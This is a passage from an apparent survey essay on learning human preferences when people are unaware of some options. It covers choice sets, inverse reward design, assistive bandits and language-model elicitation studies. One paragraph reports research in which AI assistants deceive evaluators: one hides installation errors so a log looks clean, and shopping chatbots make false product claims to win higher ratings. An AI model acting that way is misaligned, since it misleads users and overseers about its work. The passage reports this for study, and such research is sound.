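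The average regrets for A1 and A2 cancel out exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that this always happens when each pair of choice sets is as likely as the same pair swapped and the person would choose the same option from either set. The result is of little help when a person's awareness is growing, because a discovery matters most when it would have changed her choice.

They suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the harmless A2 more likely and the harmful B3 less likely. This is good advice if the person probably knew about the best option. But if she hadn't discovered an option, such as turmeric soup, assuming a large set causes the error. It seems safer here to follow their other suggestion, that the robot should check its assumed choice set with the person when her choice looks unrealistic.

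### How often people overlook options

The economics paper *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem in real purchases of car insurance. Households chose a deductible, the part of each claim that they pay themselves. The data showed which deductibles were on offer but not which ones each household had considered. In the paper's model, the choices of more than three in four households make sense only if the household did not consider every deductible on offer.

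They assumed only that each household considered some minimum number of options. If there are five deductibles and a household considered at least three, it must have chosen one of its three favourites, because it overlooked at most two. This gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. If the minimum is one, a choice reveals nothing about preferences, as with the shopper.

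Assumptions about choice sets affect the preferences that researchers infer. Earlier studies had estimated levels of risk aversion that seemed implausibly high, and many economists responded with new theories of how people evaluate risks. Barseghyan and colleagues kept expected utility theory but let choice sets vary, and could explain the data with low risk aversion.

In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) estimate choice sets and preferences together from repeated purchases. In data on breakfast cereals, ignoring the unobserved choice sets biased the estimates of people's preferences. Their method needs either long purchase histories or a small number of possible choice sets, as when each set contains the one before. A principal who discovers new options and forgets none would have choice sets like this. But the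 method estimates how choice sets and preferences are distributed across many households, while a personal assistant has only one person's history.

### Differences a person does not notice

Someone can also miss what matters when both options are in front of her. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models such comparisons as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{chooses first})}{P(\text{chooses second})} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

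*Δ* is how much better she would judge the first option to be if she considered everything relevant. *β* measures how much attention she gives to the difference, and varies between comparisons. *η* covers habits such as favouring the longer answer.

When people split almost evenly between two options, the comparison may be "hard because close" or "hard because hidden". If *η* is zero, a difference of 0.3 with *β* at 1 and a difference of 3 with *β* at 0.1 both lead people to choose the better option 57% of the time. A standard reward model treats both as small differences, and collecting more labels can't separate them. Even if the learner knows *β*, it needs about a hundred times as many labels to find out which option is better when attention is a tenth as high. If *β* is zero, as for someone who has no idea that her fish contains mercury, no number of labels will show which option is better.

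Uneven attention can also produce the wrong ranking even when a majority chooses correctly in every comparison. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because B's advantage over C is easy to see. A reward model has to give each option one score. A's narrow win over C lowers A's score towards C's, and B's large win over C raises B's score, so the model ranks B first.

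Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. If each model had a single score, the margins between models would add up, apart from chance. About 4.2% of the variation in the margins didn't fit this pattern, compared with 2.5% expected from chance, a statistically significant difference. The misfit is small, and it weakens when Xing counts ties as half a win for each side. It is consistent with uneven attention but doesn't prove it, because it could also come from pooling votes across people and prompts.

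Response times may help distinguish choices between nearly equal options from choices in which the person did not see an option. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of that difference. It is less clear that response times would reveal unawareness, since someone who doesn't know there is anything to look for has no reason to slow down.

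A person's preference between two clips of behaviour can depend on what they know about other options. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge a clip by how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. In the paper's tests, this predicted people's choices better than the usual assumption that people add up the rewards within each clip. Suppose someone watches two clips of a delivery robot, one ending six minutes from the customer and the other ten minutes away. She prefers the first, then learns of an alley that cuts the ten minutes to three, and reverses her answer although the clips are the same. The model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which she could not do before she knew about the alley.

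A person may also make a decision without using information that the learner has. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. She treats a patient when the probability of a heart attack is above a threshold, which depends on how bad she thinks each kind of mistake is. Suppose that a patient's symptoms suggest a probability of 40%, a blood test lowers it to 5%, and the doctor overlooks the test and treats him. A learner that assumes she used the test will infer that she considers a missed heart attack at least 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Her decision shows only that she considers it at least 1.5 times as bad.

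Laidlaw and Russell prove that a learner can still recover the threshold if it knows which decision rules the doctor was choosing from. If it doesn't know, recovering the threshold is harder but still possible under further conditions. In both cases the learner needs to see the doctor decide doubtful cases, because doctors with very different priorities would all make the same decision when the diagnosis is obvious.

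### People who are still learning what they like

The shopper knew what she wanted from peanuts, but other people have to try things to find out what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help them. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards she doesn't know, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the person requests an option, the robot decides which one she gets, and she experiences a reward that the robot never sees.

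If a diner already knows her tastes and only occasionally orders the wrong dish, a robot can serve her whatever she has ordered most often. Its expected total loss then stays finite however long they continue. But Chan and colleagues prove that the same policy can fail permanently with someone who is still learning what she likes. For example, she might have one bad bowl of soup and order fish from then on. The robot assumes that she prefers fish and keeps serving it, so neither of them finds out that she would usually enjoy soup more.

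The robot can avoid this if the person most often requests the option with the best average result so far. It has her retry every option at longer and longer intervals, and the rest of the time it gives her the option she has requested most often. In the long run, they almost always choose the best option.

Her requests must also carry enough information about which option is best. With four options, identifying the best one takes two bits. For the robot to be wrong at most 10% of the time, her requests must supply at least 0.8 bits.

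People who do better alone are not always easier to help. Someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one never settles on one option, so she keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. But when each result is either good or bad, a robot can infer from her next request whether the last one turned out well. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can use this information to do as well as the best possible learner.

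They also trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds with four options, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robots' help changed a person's total reward.

| How the person chooses | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she already knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
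| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners did worse with the robot's help than without it when the robot's model ignored that they were learning. Assuming the wrong learning strategy could also do harm. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help even when the robot had the right model, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the robot.

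These people followed simple rules and knew from the start which options existed. But a principal who has never heard of turmeric soup can't request it, so retrying old options will not be enough, and the robot has to offer her the soup.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what a system can infer about a person's preferences by only watching her choices. They first assume that her average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. The system can then find her best option by predicting that it is whatever she chose last. But no method can reliably recover how much she values the other options, because she could end up eating fish every night without revealing whether she prefers soup to bread. This is a problem if fish disappears from the menu, or if the system has to decide whether a risky new recipe is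 worth trying.

The system can learn more about her tastes if she keeps making a few mistakes, choosing noisily according to the standard choice rule, while her estimates of her own tastes approach the truth. It can then work out her utilities from how often she picks each option, apart from a constant that it fixes by convention.

### What to do with labels given before a discovery

Suppose the shopper says she had never noticed the cheap peanuts. The learner has already recorded ten of her purchases, and could give them less weight, correct them or delete them.

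*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a training method that gives older labels less weight because preferences can drift over time. This suits gradual changes of taste, but not choices made when the person hadn't seen an option. Halving the weight of one peanut purchase lowers the learner's credence in "values packaging" from 0.88 to 0.73, which is still too high. If the learner discounts everything from that period, it also loses good evidence about her taste in coffee.

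Correcting the record means keeping the choice but changing the list of options she chose from. The purchase is then no evidence about which of the two packs she prefers. But if she had also looked at a bag of almonds, the purchase is still evidence that she prefers the flashy peanuts to almonds, and deleting the record would lose that evidence. So correction is better than either alternative when the learner knows the past choice set and has no sign that her tastes have changed. If the learner knows the choice set only roughly, it can average over the possible sets, as in the calculation that gave 0.63.

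Correcting for what people didn't see can't recover a distinction they weren't making. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people who judge an AI system's work after seeing only part of it, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one example, an assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation, and the person prefers the clean-looking log. Lang and colleagues show that a learner that knows what people saw, and what they believed about the rest, can sometimes recover what those people value. In other cases, several different sets of values fit the judgments equally well.

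Dietrich's weighted average for "soup" shows how this happens. Suppose the woman valued soup at 1.2 and turmeric soup had a weight of 0.1. Turmeric soup and plain soup could then be worth 3 and 1, 1.2 each, or 12 and 0. Her situation was also harder than the one Lang and colleagues analyse, because she had no belief about turmeric for the learner to use.

In such cases the learner needs new labels. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, provide evidence that people give better labels when they know how things turned out. They trained shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers. When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell below zero, partly because the chatbot learned to make false claims about the products. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before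 rating, satisfaction and true value both rose. They also report better results with real people.

A learner can keep some of its inferences and replace others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this approach to robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee might steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to the distance from other people. The robot keeps what it inferred about the laptop, resets its estimate for the distance to people, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements. In simulations, this gave 13% better results after five questions than starting from everything the demonstrations seemed to show. Discounting only the irrelevant objects helped less, so much of the gain came from dropping misleading evidence about what the person had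 neglected.

The method depends on sorting the evidence correctly. When the robot wrongly classified a feature as one the person had neglected, it discarded good information and started out worse. The method also needs a list of candidate features, so it can't reset its estimate for a feature that isn't on the list.

Telling people what to focus on helped too, and in a study with 12 participants it made the questions easier to answer. But in simulations with only one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few focused questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. A meal planner that asked the woman only about turmeric could likewise learn that she loves it in soup without learning how much more she would pay for it.

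## Acting when a new outcome has not yet been judged

The woman has heard of turmeric but hasn't tasted it, and the meal planner has to serve dinner tonight. It has to decide how much to change its model of her and whether to serve her turmeric soup. Conservative revision, which changes as few recorded preferences as possible, settles only how to change the model. One planner could keep every old entry, give turmeric soup the average score of her other soups, and serve it at once. Another could discard everything it had inferred about soup and serve fish until it knew more. The second planner would revise its model drastically but act cautiously, which means avoiding outcomes whose value to the principal is still unknown.

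### A stated reward as evidence

One method for cautious action starts from the fact that engineers overlook some situations when they write reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to meet grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and penalises it for crossing grass. She doesn't think of lava. Her function still gives lava a score, but the score is arbitrary, and a robot that takes it literally may drive into the lava.

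Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants, just as other methods treat choices as evidence. It assumes that she is more likely to write a function if it would lead to behaviour she truly wants in the environment she had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's credence in each candidate for the true reward:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

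Here *w* is a candidate, a list of weights for features such as grass and lava. *w̃* is the list Alice wrote, and *M̃* is the training environment. *φ̃* measures how much of each feature the robot would meet there if it followed *w̃*, so *w*·*φ̃* is how good its behaviour would be if *w* were the true reward. *β* measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions, and *P*(*w*) is the robot's prior credence in *w*. *Z̃*(*w*) sums the same exponential over all the functions she could have written. Without it, the robot would favour candidates that rate all behaviour highly.

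There is no lava in the training environment, so the amount of lava in *φ̃* is zero whatever Alice writes. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the numerator or on *Z̃*(*w*). If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, its beliefs about lava don't change. For example, if it began with equal credence in lava weights of −10, 0 and 10, it would still have equal credence in them after reading Alice's function, however much it learned about grass. A meal planner could treat "fish over soup" the same way, as evidence about the kinds of dinner the woman had in mind when she said it.

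### Planning for the worst case

Being uncertain about lava makes no difference to a robot that maximises expected reward, because it uses only the average weight. The average of −10, 0 and 10 is 0, so the robot would take any shortcut through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of candidates *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, and score each step of a route by whichever candidate rates it lowest:

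$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(s)$$

*ξ* is a route, *s* is a step on it, and *φ*(*s*) lists the features at that step. If the sample includes all three lava weights, a lava cell now scores −10, and the robot goes around it unless the detour would lower the score by more than that.

The choice of zero point affects a planner that uses worst-case scores, but not one that maximises expected reward. If a meal planner scored every dish relative to fish, it would serve turmeric soup only if the soup beat fish under every candidate. If it scored them relative to the soup instead, it would serve fish only if fish beat the soup under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting zero at the average features from training, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour similar to what it would have done in training.

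The tests used simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that identified lava. In a harder version, it received only 50 numbers for each cell, and Alice's function came from samples of grass, dirt and target cells. In both versions, the robot that treated her function as evidence avoided lava better than one that took it literally.

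All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into grass, dirt or target, because it could label lava as a target. Similarly, a meal planner that records every dinner as "fish", "soup" or "bread" would record turmeric soup as "soup" and have no sign that caution was needed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. If the woman hates turmeric under even one of the meal planner's candidates, the planner may never serve it to her, even if she loves it under all the others. It then never gets the evidence that would rule out that candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

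### Asking the designer

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. It builds on active inverse reward design (Mindermann et al., 2019), in which the robot shows the designer several reward functions and asks which would work best in a training environment. In Liampas's method, the robot asks about batches of new environments it encounters during use, and carries what it learns from each batch over to the next.

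Asking about varied environments helped more than asking repeatedly about one. With a single environment, the robot came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. With batches of environments, it identified the true reward after 10 to 30 updates, each using one answer about one environment.

In another experiment, each batch introduced new features. The robot performed optimally after about 40 updates. While the robot was still very unsure of the reward, the cautious planner chose routes with about half the reward variance of those chosen by a planner that maximised expected reward.

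These results are encouraging, but the robot's reward function had a place for every feature from the start. The questions were also all answered by a program that knew the true reward and could judge new features as soon as they appeared, whereas the woman can't judge a flavour she has never tasted. With ten updates per batch, the robot reached its best performance after four of the six batches, before the last new features had appeared, so we can learn little from the experiment about how well it learned those features.

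Liampas also compared several degrees of caution. A mild penalty, which subtracts the variance of the possible rewards from their average, worked best. Stronger caution could cause "blindness to success", where the robot stays somewhere safe and ignores its goal.

Even the mild penalty can produce strange choices. Suppose turmeric soup is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the woman. The average is 1 and the variance is 9, so the soup scores −8. The planner would rather serve a dinner that is certain to disgust her, which scores −5. A worst-case planner would score the soup at −2 and serve it instead.

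### Leaving the new outcome unranked

The planner could leave turmeric soup unranked instead of giving it a pessimistic score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often have "preferential gaps", where they neither prefer one option to the other nor like both equally. If the woman liked fish and turmeric soup equally, a slightly better piece of fish would make her prefer the fish, but it might not if she still has a preferential gap between them.

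Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that ranks everything may keep promoting some outcomes over others before people have formed a preference. For example, it might push someone towards the career it rates highest. A worst-case planner can do this too, as when it keeps steering the woman towards fish.

A planner can represent a gap by giving an option a range of utilities. If turmeric soup is worth between −2 and 4 and fish is worth 2, the planner can't rank them, but it can still rank the soup above a dinner worth −3.

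Gaps in a ranking can leave a system with a worse option when it makes several choices in a row. Suppose the planner replaces fish with turmeric soup, which it may do because neither ranks higher. It then replaces turmeric soup with plain soup, worth 1, for the same reason. The woman ends up with a dinner that ranks below the original fish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to a rule that prevents this by barring an agent from accepting any option worse than one it has already turned down.

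The rule still allows either fish or turmeric soup tonight, so the planner needs another way to choose. Serving the usual dinner is a reasonable fallback. Unlike a low score, a gap in the record doesn't imply that the woman dislikes turmeric. She has never tasted it, so a spoonful of soup could fill the gap. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are mainly concerned with gaps that come from conflicting values, such as political freedom and material security, and more experience may not fill those.

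### Expecting discoveries that cannot yet be described

People can also expect surprises without knowing what they will be. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, extend their earlier theory to cover this by adding an outcome called "none of the above". In their example, a patient chooses between two medications, each of which could succeed or fail. The extra outcome adds five conceivable states to the usual four, in each of which at least one medication has an effect nobody has described.

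The theory infers the patient's attitude to the unknown from her bets, so it allows only bets that someone could settle. A bet can include an undescribed outcome only in states where something new turns up, since only then could someone deliver it. Her choices among these bets reveal how likely she thinks a surprise is and what utility she gives it, which is lower if she fears the unknown and higher if it excites her.

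Suppose success is worth 10 to her and failure 0. She thinks the older medication has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, so it is worth 6. She gives the newer one a 70% chance of success, a 20% chance of failure and a 10% chance of an undescribed outcome, so it is worth 7 + 0.1*u*, where *u* is her utility for the undescribed outcome. She will choose the older medication only if *u* is below −10. Karni and Vierø suggest that someone who bets on the newer medication to succeed but takes the older one shows that she knows there may be outcomes she is unaware of.

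A discovery can also change how much more she expects to discover. Exploring an unknown region of the Earth leaves less to explore, but finding the structure of DNA raised new questions. The theory allows the total probability of a surprise to rise or fall, while the ratios between the probabilities of outcomes she could already describe stay the same, as in reverse Bayesianism.

A meal planner could use this theory to estimate how often the woman would welcome an unfamiliar dish. But *u* reflects her attitude to the unknown in general, and the theory doesn't link *u* to how much she will value turmeric once she knows about it.

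### Foreseeing a change of mind

Steele and Stefánsson reject a catch-all possibility as a general model of unawareness, but they accept one for someone who suspects she is missing something. One of their examples is a policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She might favour this in every situation she can describe and still decide against it because of possibilities she can't describe. Her decision is consistent with maximising expected utility if she gives the catch-all a low enough value.

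They argue, however, that she shouldn't expect her preferences to change in a particular direction. Under their principle of Preference Awareness Reflection, someone who expects nothing to happen except that she becomes more aware shouldn't expect her ranking of two options to change. If the woman expects to prefer turmeric soup to fish once she is more aware, she should prefer it now.

"Expects" here refers to an average, so she can still think a reversal is likely. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that turmeric soup will turn out to be worth 1 to her and a 30% chance that it will be worth 6. The average is 2.5, so she prefers the soup to fish, which is worth 2 to her, even though she will probably end up preferring fish.

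Steele and Stefánsson defend the principle by pointing out that someone who violates it would pay to limit her own future choices. If the woman prefers fish now but expects to prefer turmeric soup when she is more aware, she should be willing to pay to prevent herself from switching, and so to act on less information. They acknowledge that limiting one's choices can be sensible, as when a father who remembers the sleepless nights has a vasectomy so that he can't have another child if he later wants one. But the father may understand what is at stake better now than he will later, whereas the woman expects to understand more later.

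The principle doesn't apply if the experience will change the woman's fundamental values, because she will then have gained more than awareness. It therefore doesn't cover the transformative choices that Paul describes.

The principle is also a reason to keep caution out of the planner's model of her preferences. In the example with an average of 2.5, a worst-case planner scores turmeric soup at 1, below fish, although it expects to score the soup above fish after learning more. If it recorded this as her ranking, it would attribute to her a preference that violates the principle. The planner should instead record the two possible values and their probabilities, and apply its caution only when it chooses dinner. It may have good reason to take fewer risks with her dinner than she would.

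### Thinking before choosing

A well-known theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that, under standard assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar result for people who are unsure of their own values. In their model, someone takes the option she currently considers best and splits it into two more specific options that she hadn't distinguished before. Suppose these turn out to be worth *u*₁ and *u*₂, and she gives the first a probability of *q* if she chooses the original option without specifying further. The original option was then worth

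$$U_0 = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\right]$$

After the split, she can choose the better of the two options. The larger of two different numbers is greater than a weighted average of them, so she should expect to gain from the split if the options might differ in value.

For example, the woman values fish at 2 and has never considered how it is cooked. She suspects that, on reflection, she would value either grilled or poached fish at 3 and the other at 1, but doesn't know which. If she leaves the cooking method to chance, her dinner is worth 2 on average, but if she first works out which she prefers, she can choose the one worth 3.

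The result depends on several assumptions:

- Her current valuation must equal the average of what she expects to think later, much as in Steele and Stefánsson's principle.
- She must be able to choose between the more specific options. If the restaurant decides how to cook the fish, knowing which she prefers doesn't help.
- She must split an option that is currently the best or tied for best. Splitting "soup" gains her nothing if even the best soup is worth less than fish.
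- Her values must become more precise without being transformed.
- Thinking must be free. If it has a cost and each further split is expected to gain her less than the last, she should stop when the next gain would be smaller than the cost.

London and Mohseni treat an entirely new option as part of a catch-all, so the result can also cover expansion. But the woman must have some idea of how valuable her discoveries might be, because someone who doesn't suspect that she is missing anything has no reason to stop and think.

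Thinking first can also help with the conflicts of value that concern Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Suppose fish is healthier and soup is cheaper, and the woman can't decide how much each matters. If she splits "soup" into different kinds, she may find that lentil soup is both healthier than fish and cheaper than her usual soup. London and Mohseni prove that she has some chance of discovering this, provided she doesn't already rule it out.

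### Acting, waiting and asking

A small example shows when each approach works best. Fish is worth 2, and turmeric soup is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2. The planner could do one of the following:

- **Always serve fish**, as a worst-case planner would.
- **Serve the soup tonight**, and keep serving it if she likes it.
- **Wait**, serving fish for three dinners, after which she will have tasted turmeric at a friend's house.
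- **Ask** whether she thinks she would like it, at a cost of 0.3 for her time.

After she answers, the planner takes whichever of the other three approaches then has the highest expected value. The table gives the expected total value of each approach. In the last column, soup she dislikes is worth −6 instead of −2.

| Approach | One dinner | Five dinners | Five dinners, with a worse bad outcome |
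|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve fish | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Serve the soup tonight | 1 | 13 | 11 |
| Wait for three dinners | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Ask, if her answer is right 80% of the time | 2.1 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Ask, if her answer is only a guess | 1.7 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

Always serving fish is close to the best choice if there is only one dinner, but it is a poor policy over five because the planner never finds out whether she likes the soup. Serving the soup tonight is worse than serving fish for a single dinner but better over five, since one bad dinner can lead to four better ones. Waiting is better than serving the soup straight away if a bad soup would be bad enough. The table is based on the assumption that she recovers fully from a bad dinner. If turmeric could cause a severe allergic reaction, the later dinners might not make up for it.

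Asking is the best option in every column if the woman is right 80% of the time. For a single dinner the advantage is small, and she has to be right more than about 77% of the time for asking to beat serving fish. The result therefore depends on how well she can predict her reaction to something she has never tried, and on whether the planner asks a question that helps her predict it.

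## What elicitation studies show about people discovering what they want

If the meal planner asks the woman whether she has any allergies, she can answer from memory, but asking whether she has tried turmeric in soup brings up something she had never considered. The planner will probably predict her orders better after either answer, so better predictions don't show whether she discovered something new or only stated more clearly what she already wanted.

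A person gives stronger evidence of discovery when she reports that an issue is new to her or changes a standard she had already written down. A second judgment of an option she had judged before would be the most useful evidence, because it would show whether her preference had changed. Studies of elicitation (getting people to express their preferences) contain very few of these second judgments.

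### Interviews by a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 asked some participants open-ended questions and others yes-or-no questions. It gave a third group made-up borderline cases to judge, such as stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss. Comparison groups instead wrote a description of their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing articles.

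The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each combination of subject and method. Afterwards they all judged a set of new examples, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said or written. Its score was the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person answered "no", it scored 0.2. A second measure also rewarded methods that raised the score early in the five minutes.

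Interviews did better than written descriptions in 6 of the 10 comparisons that Li and colleagues count, and in 7 of 10 on the measure that rewards speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on all three subjects, although the sample was too small to establish the difference on stealing bread. Interviews also did better than labelling on articles, where open-ended questions did particularly well. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

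One would expect gains like these even if nobody discovered anything, because an interviewer can remind people of things they know but would forget to write down. Some other results come closer to discovery. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Unlike someone who has never heard of turmeric, this person had probably seen such addresses before. But forgetting a possibility also counts as unawareness under Steele and Stefánsson's broad definition. The written rule worked like a default, since it covered the addresses the participant had in mind and the participant made an exception when a different one came up. A system that treated the rule as a fixed preference would have rejected an address its user accepted.

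People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. On a seven-point scale, those who had written about articles rated their descriptions' coverage 5.3 on average. After they saw the test examples, the average fell to 3.9. Among those who had written about stealing bread, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8. The descriptions had evidently left things out, but these ratings don't show whether the writers had never considered the missing points or just hadn't mentioned them.

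Li and colleagues asked about this more directly, by having participants rate how much the chatbot had raised issues they "hadn't previously considered". The ratings were higher for email addresses and stealing bread than for articles. That makes sense, because the first two subjects have trickier borderline cases. But the ratings are self-reports, and someone can find an issue new and interesting without changing her mind.

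### Whether the interviews changed people's judgements

Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had influenced people by comparing participants who were interviewed with those who wrote a description. For each test question, similar proportions of the two groups answered "yes". This is some evidence that GPT-4 didn't push everyone in the same direction.

It is much weaker evidence that individuals kept their old judgements. If interviews lead five people to switch from "yes" to "no" and five others to switch from "no" to "yes", the proportion who say "yes" stays the same. The groups were also small. For articles, 30 people wrote descriptions and 92 had interviews. On a question that divides people evenly, chance alone could easily make the two proportions differ by up to about 20 percentage points, although a consistent shift across many questions would be easier to see.

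Another problem is that the test examples can themselves make people aware of new options. A person who has written only about ".com" addresses becomes aware of ".edu" when she reaches it in the test, so she answers with the same possibility in mind as someone who discussed it with the chatbot. The two groups could therefore give the same answers even if the interviews had produced many discoveries.

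### Choosing the most informative question

Several of the same researchers tried a more systematic way of choosing questions in a follow-up study. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, describe a system called OPEN. GPT-4 first lists ten topics that could affect which news articles someone wants to read. The system then keeps a probability distribution over how much weight the reader gives to each topic, and looks for the comparison that should reduce its uncertainty the most:

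$$\text{EIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid y, q)\right]$$

Here *q* is a question, *y* is the reader's answer and *θ* is her list of weights. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer will reduce the system's uncertainty. GPT-4 then rewrites the chosen comparison in ordinary language and adds two example articles.

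Suppose the system assigns equal probability to a reader valuing science articles 2 units more than politics and to her valuing them 2 units less, which is one bit of uncertainty. Under the standard choice rule with β = 1, she picks her preferred topic 88% of the time, so asking her to choose between them removes about 0.47 bits of that uncertainty on average.

A question about something outside the ten topics removes no uncertainty about their weights, unless its answer also depends on one of those weights. So if turmeric isn't on a meal planner's list of features, the question that could help the woman most may get the lowest possible score. Handa and colleagues kept their list fixed, but suggest that a future version could add features when the existing ones don't explain a person's choices.

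In tests of OPEN and several alternatives, 39 to 48 people per condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN learned to predict these choices better than the systems that relied on GPT-4 alone. Participants also rated how much the chatbot had raised issues they hadn't considered, and how well its questions had covered their preferences, both before and after they saw the test articles.

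The main difference Handa and colleagues point out in these ratings concerns comparisons that GPT-4 wrote without the Bayesian model. Participants thought these questions covered their preferences well, but their ratings dropped significantly after they saw the test articles. The questions also hadn't led to more accurate predictions. Handa and colleagues don't single out any method as better at raising new issues. The drop in ratings suggests that a learner shouldn't stop asking just because its principal feels the questions have covered everything.

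Participants in the study also ranked the ten topics by importance. These rankings predicted their choices poorly, and the weights that OPEN had learned from their answers predicted them better. The participants had seen all ten topics, so they were aware of each one, but they couldn't say accurately how much it mattered to them. This is a reason to learn from choices as well as statements, but it doesn't show that people's tastes change.

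### Standards that change while people use them

Grading examples can reveal more about how people discover what they want than answering questions does, because graders often write down their standards first. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* with EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs automatically. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and generates several candidate checks for each one. Meanwhile the developer grades some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

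Nine practitioners tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. Most worked on a task in which a model had to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Shankar and colleagues noticed that participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. They call the resulting changes in participants' criteria "criteria drift".

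Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new sort of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which the model had extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items were proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

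The hashtag case looks like a real refinement. The participant had a rule against hashtags, then realised it could mean leaving out only the symbol or the company as well. Other participants disagreed about which they wanted. A learner that had stored "no hashtags" as a general preference would have had to find out which meaning to keep, much as the meal planner has to work out what "soup" covered.

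The proper-noun case is harder to interpret. Shankar and colleagues describe such participants as adjusting their criteria to fit the model's behavior, so the participants may simply have lowered their standards. Suppose a grader values an output with three out of three proper nouns at 3 and one with two out of three at 2. If she lowers her pass mark from 3 to 2, the second output changes from bad to good, but she values both outputs exactly as before. A good-or-bad grade depends on both how much someone likes an output and how much she demands, so criteria drift doesn't by itself count against Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences.

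Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, which comes closest to the second verdicts that a preference learner needs. But the study doesn't report how many grades they changed or whether a new type of output caused each change. Someone might change a grade because she graded carelessly the first time.

Another participant did the opposite, twice giving an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades despite not thinking the output was bad. This looks like conservative revision, since it protected the old judgements, but it made the data less accurate. A learner would have counted the new grades as further support for a standard the participant had started to doubt.

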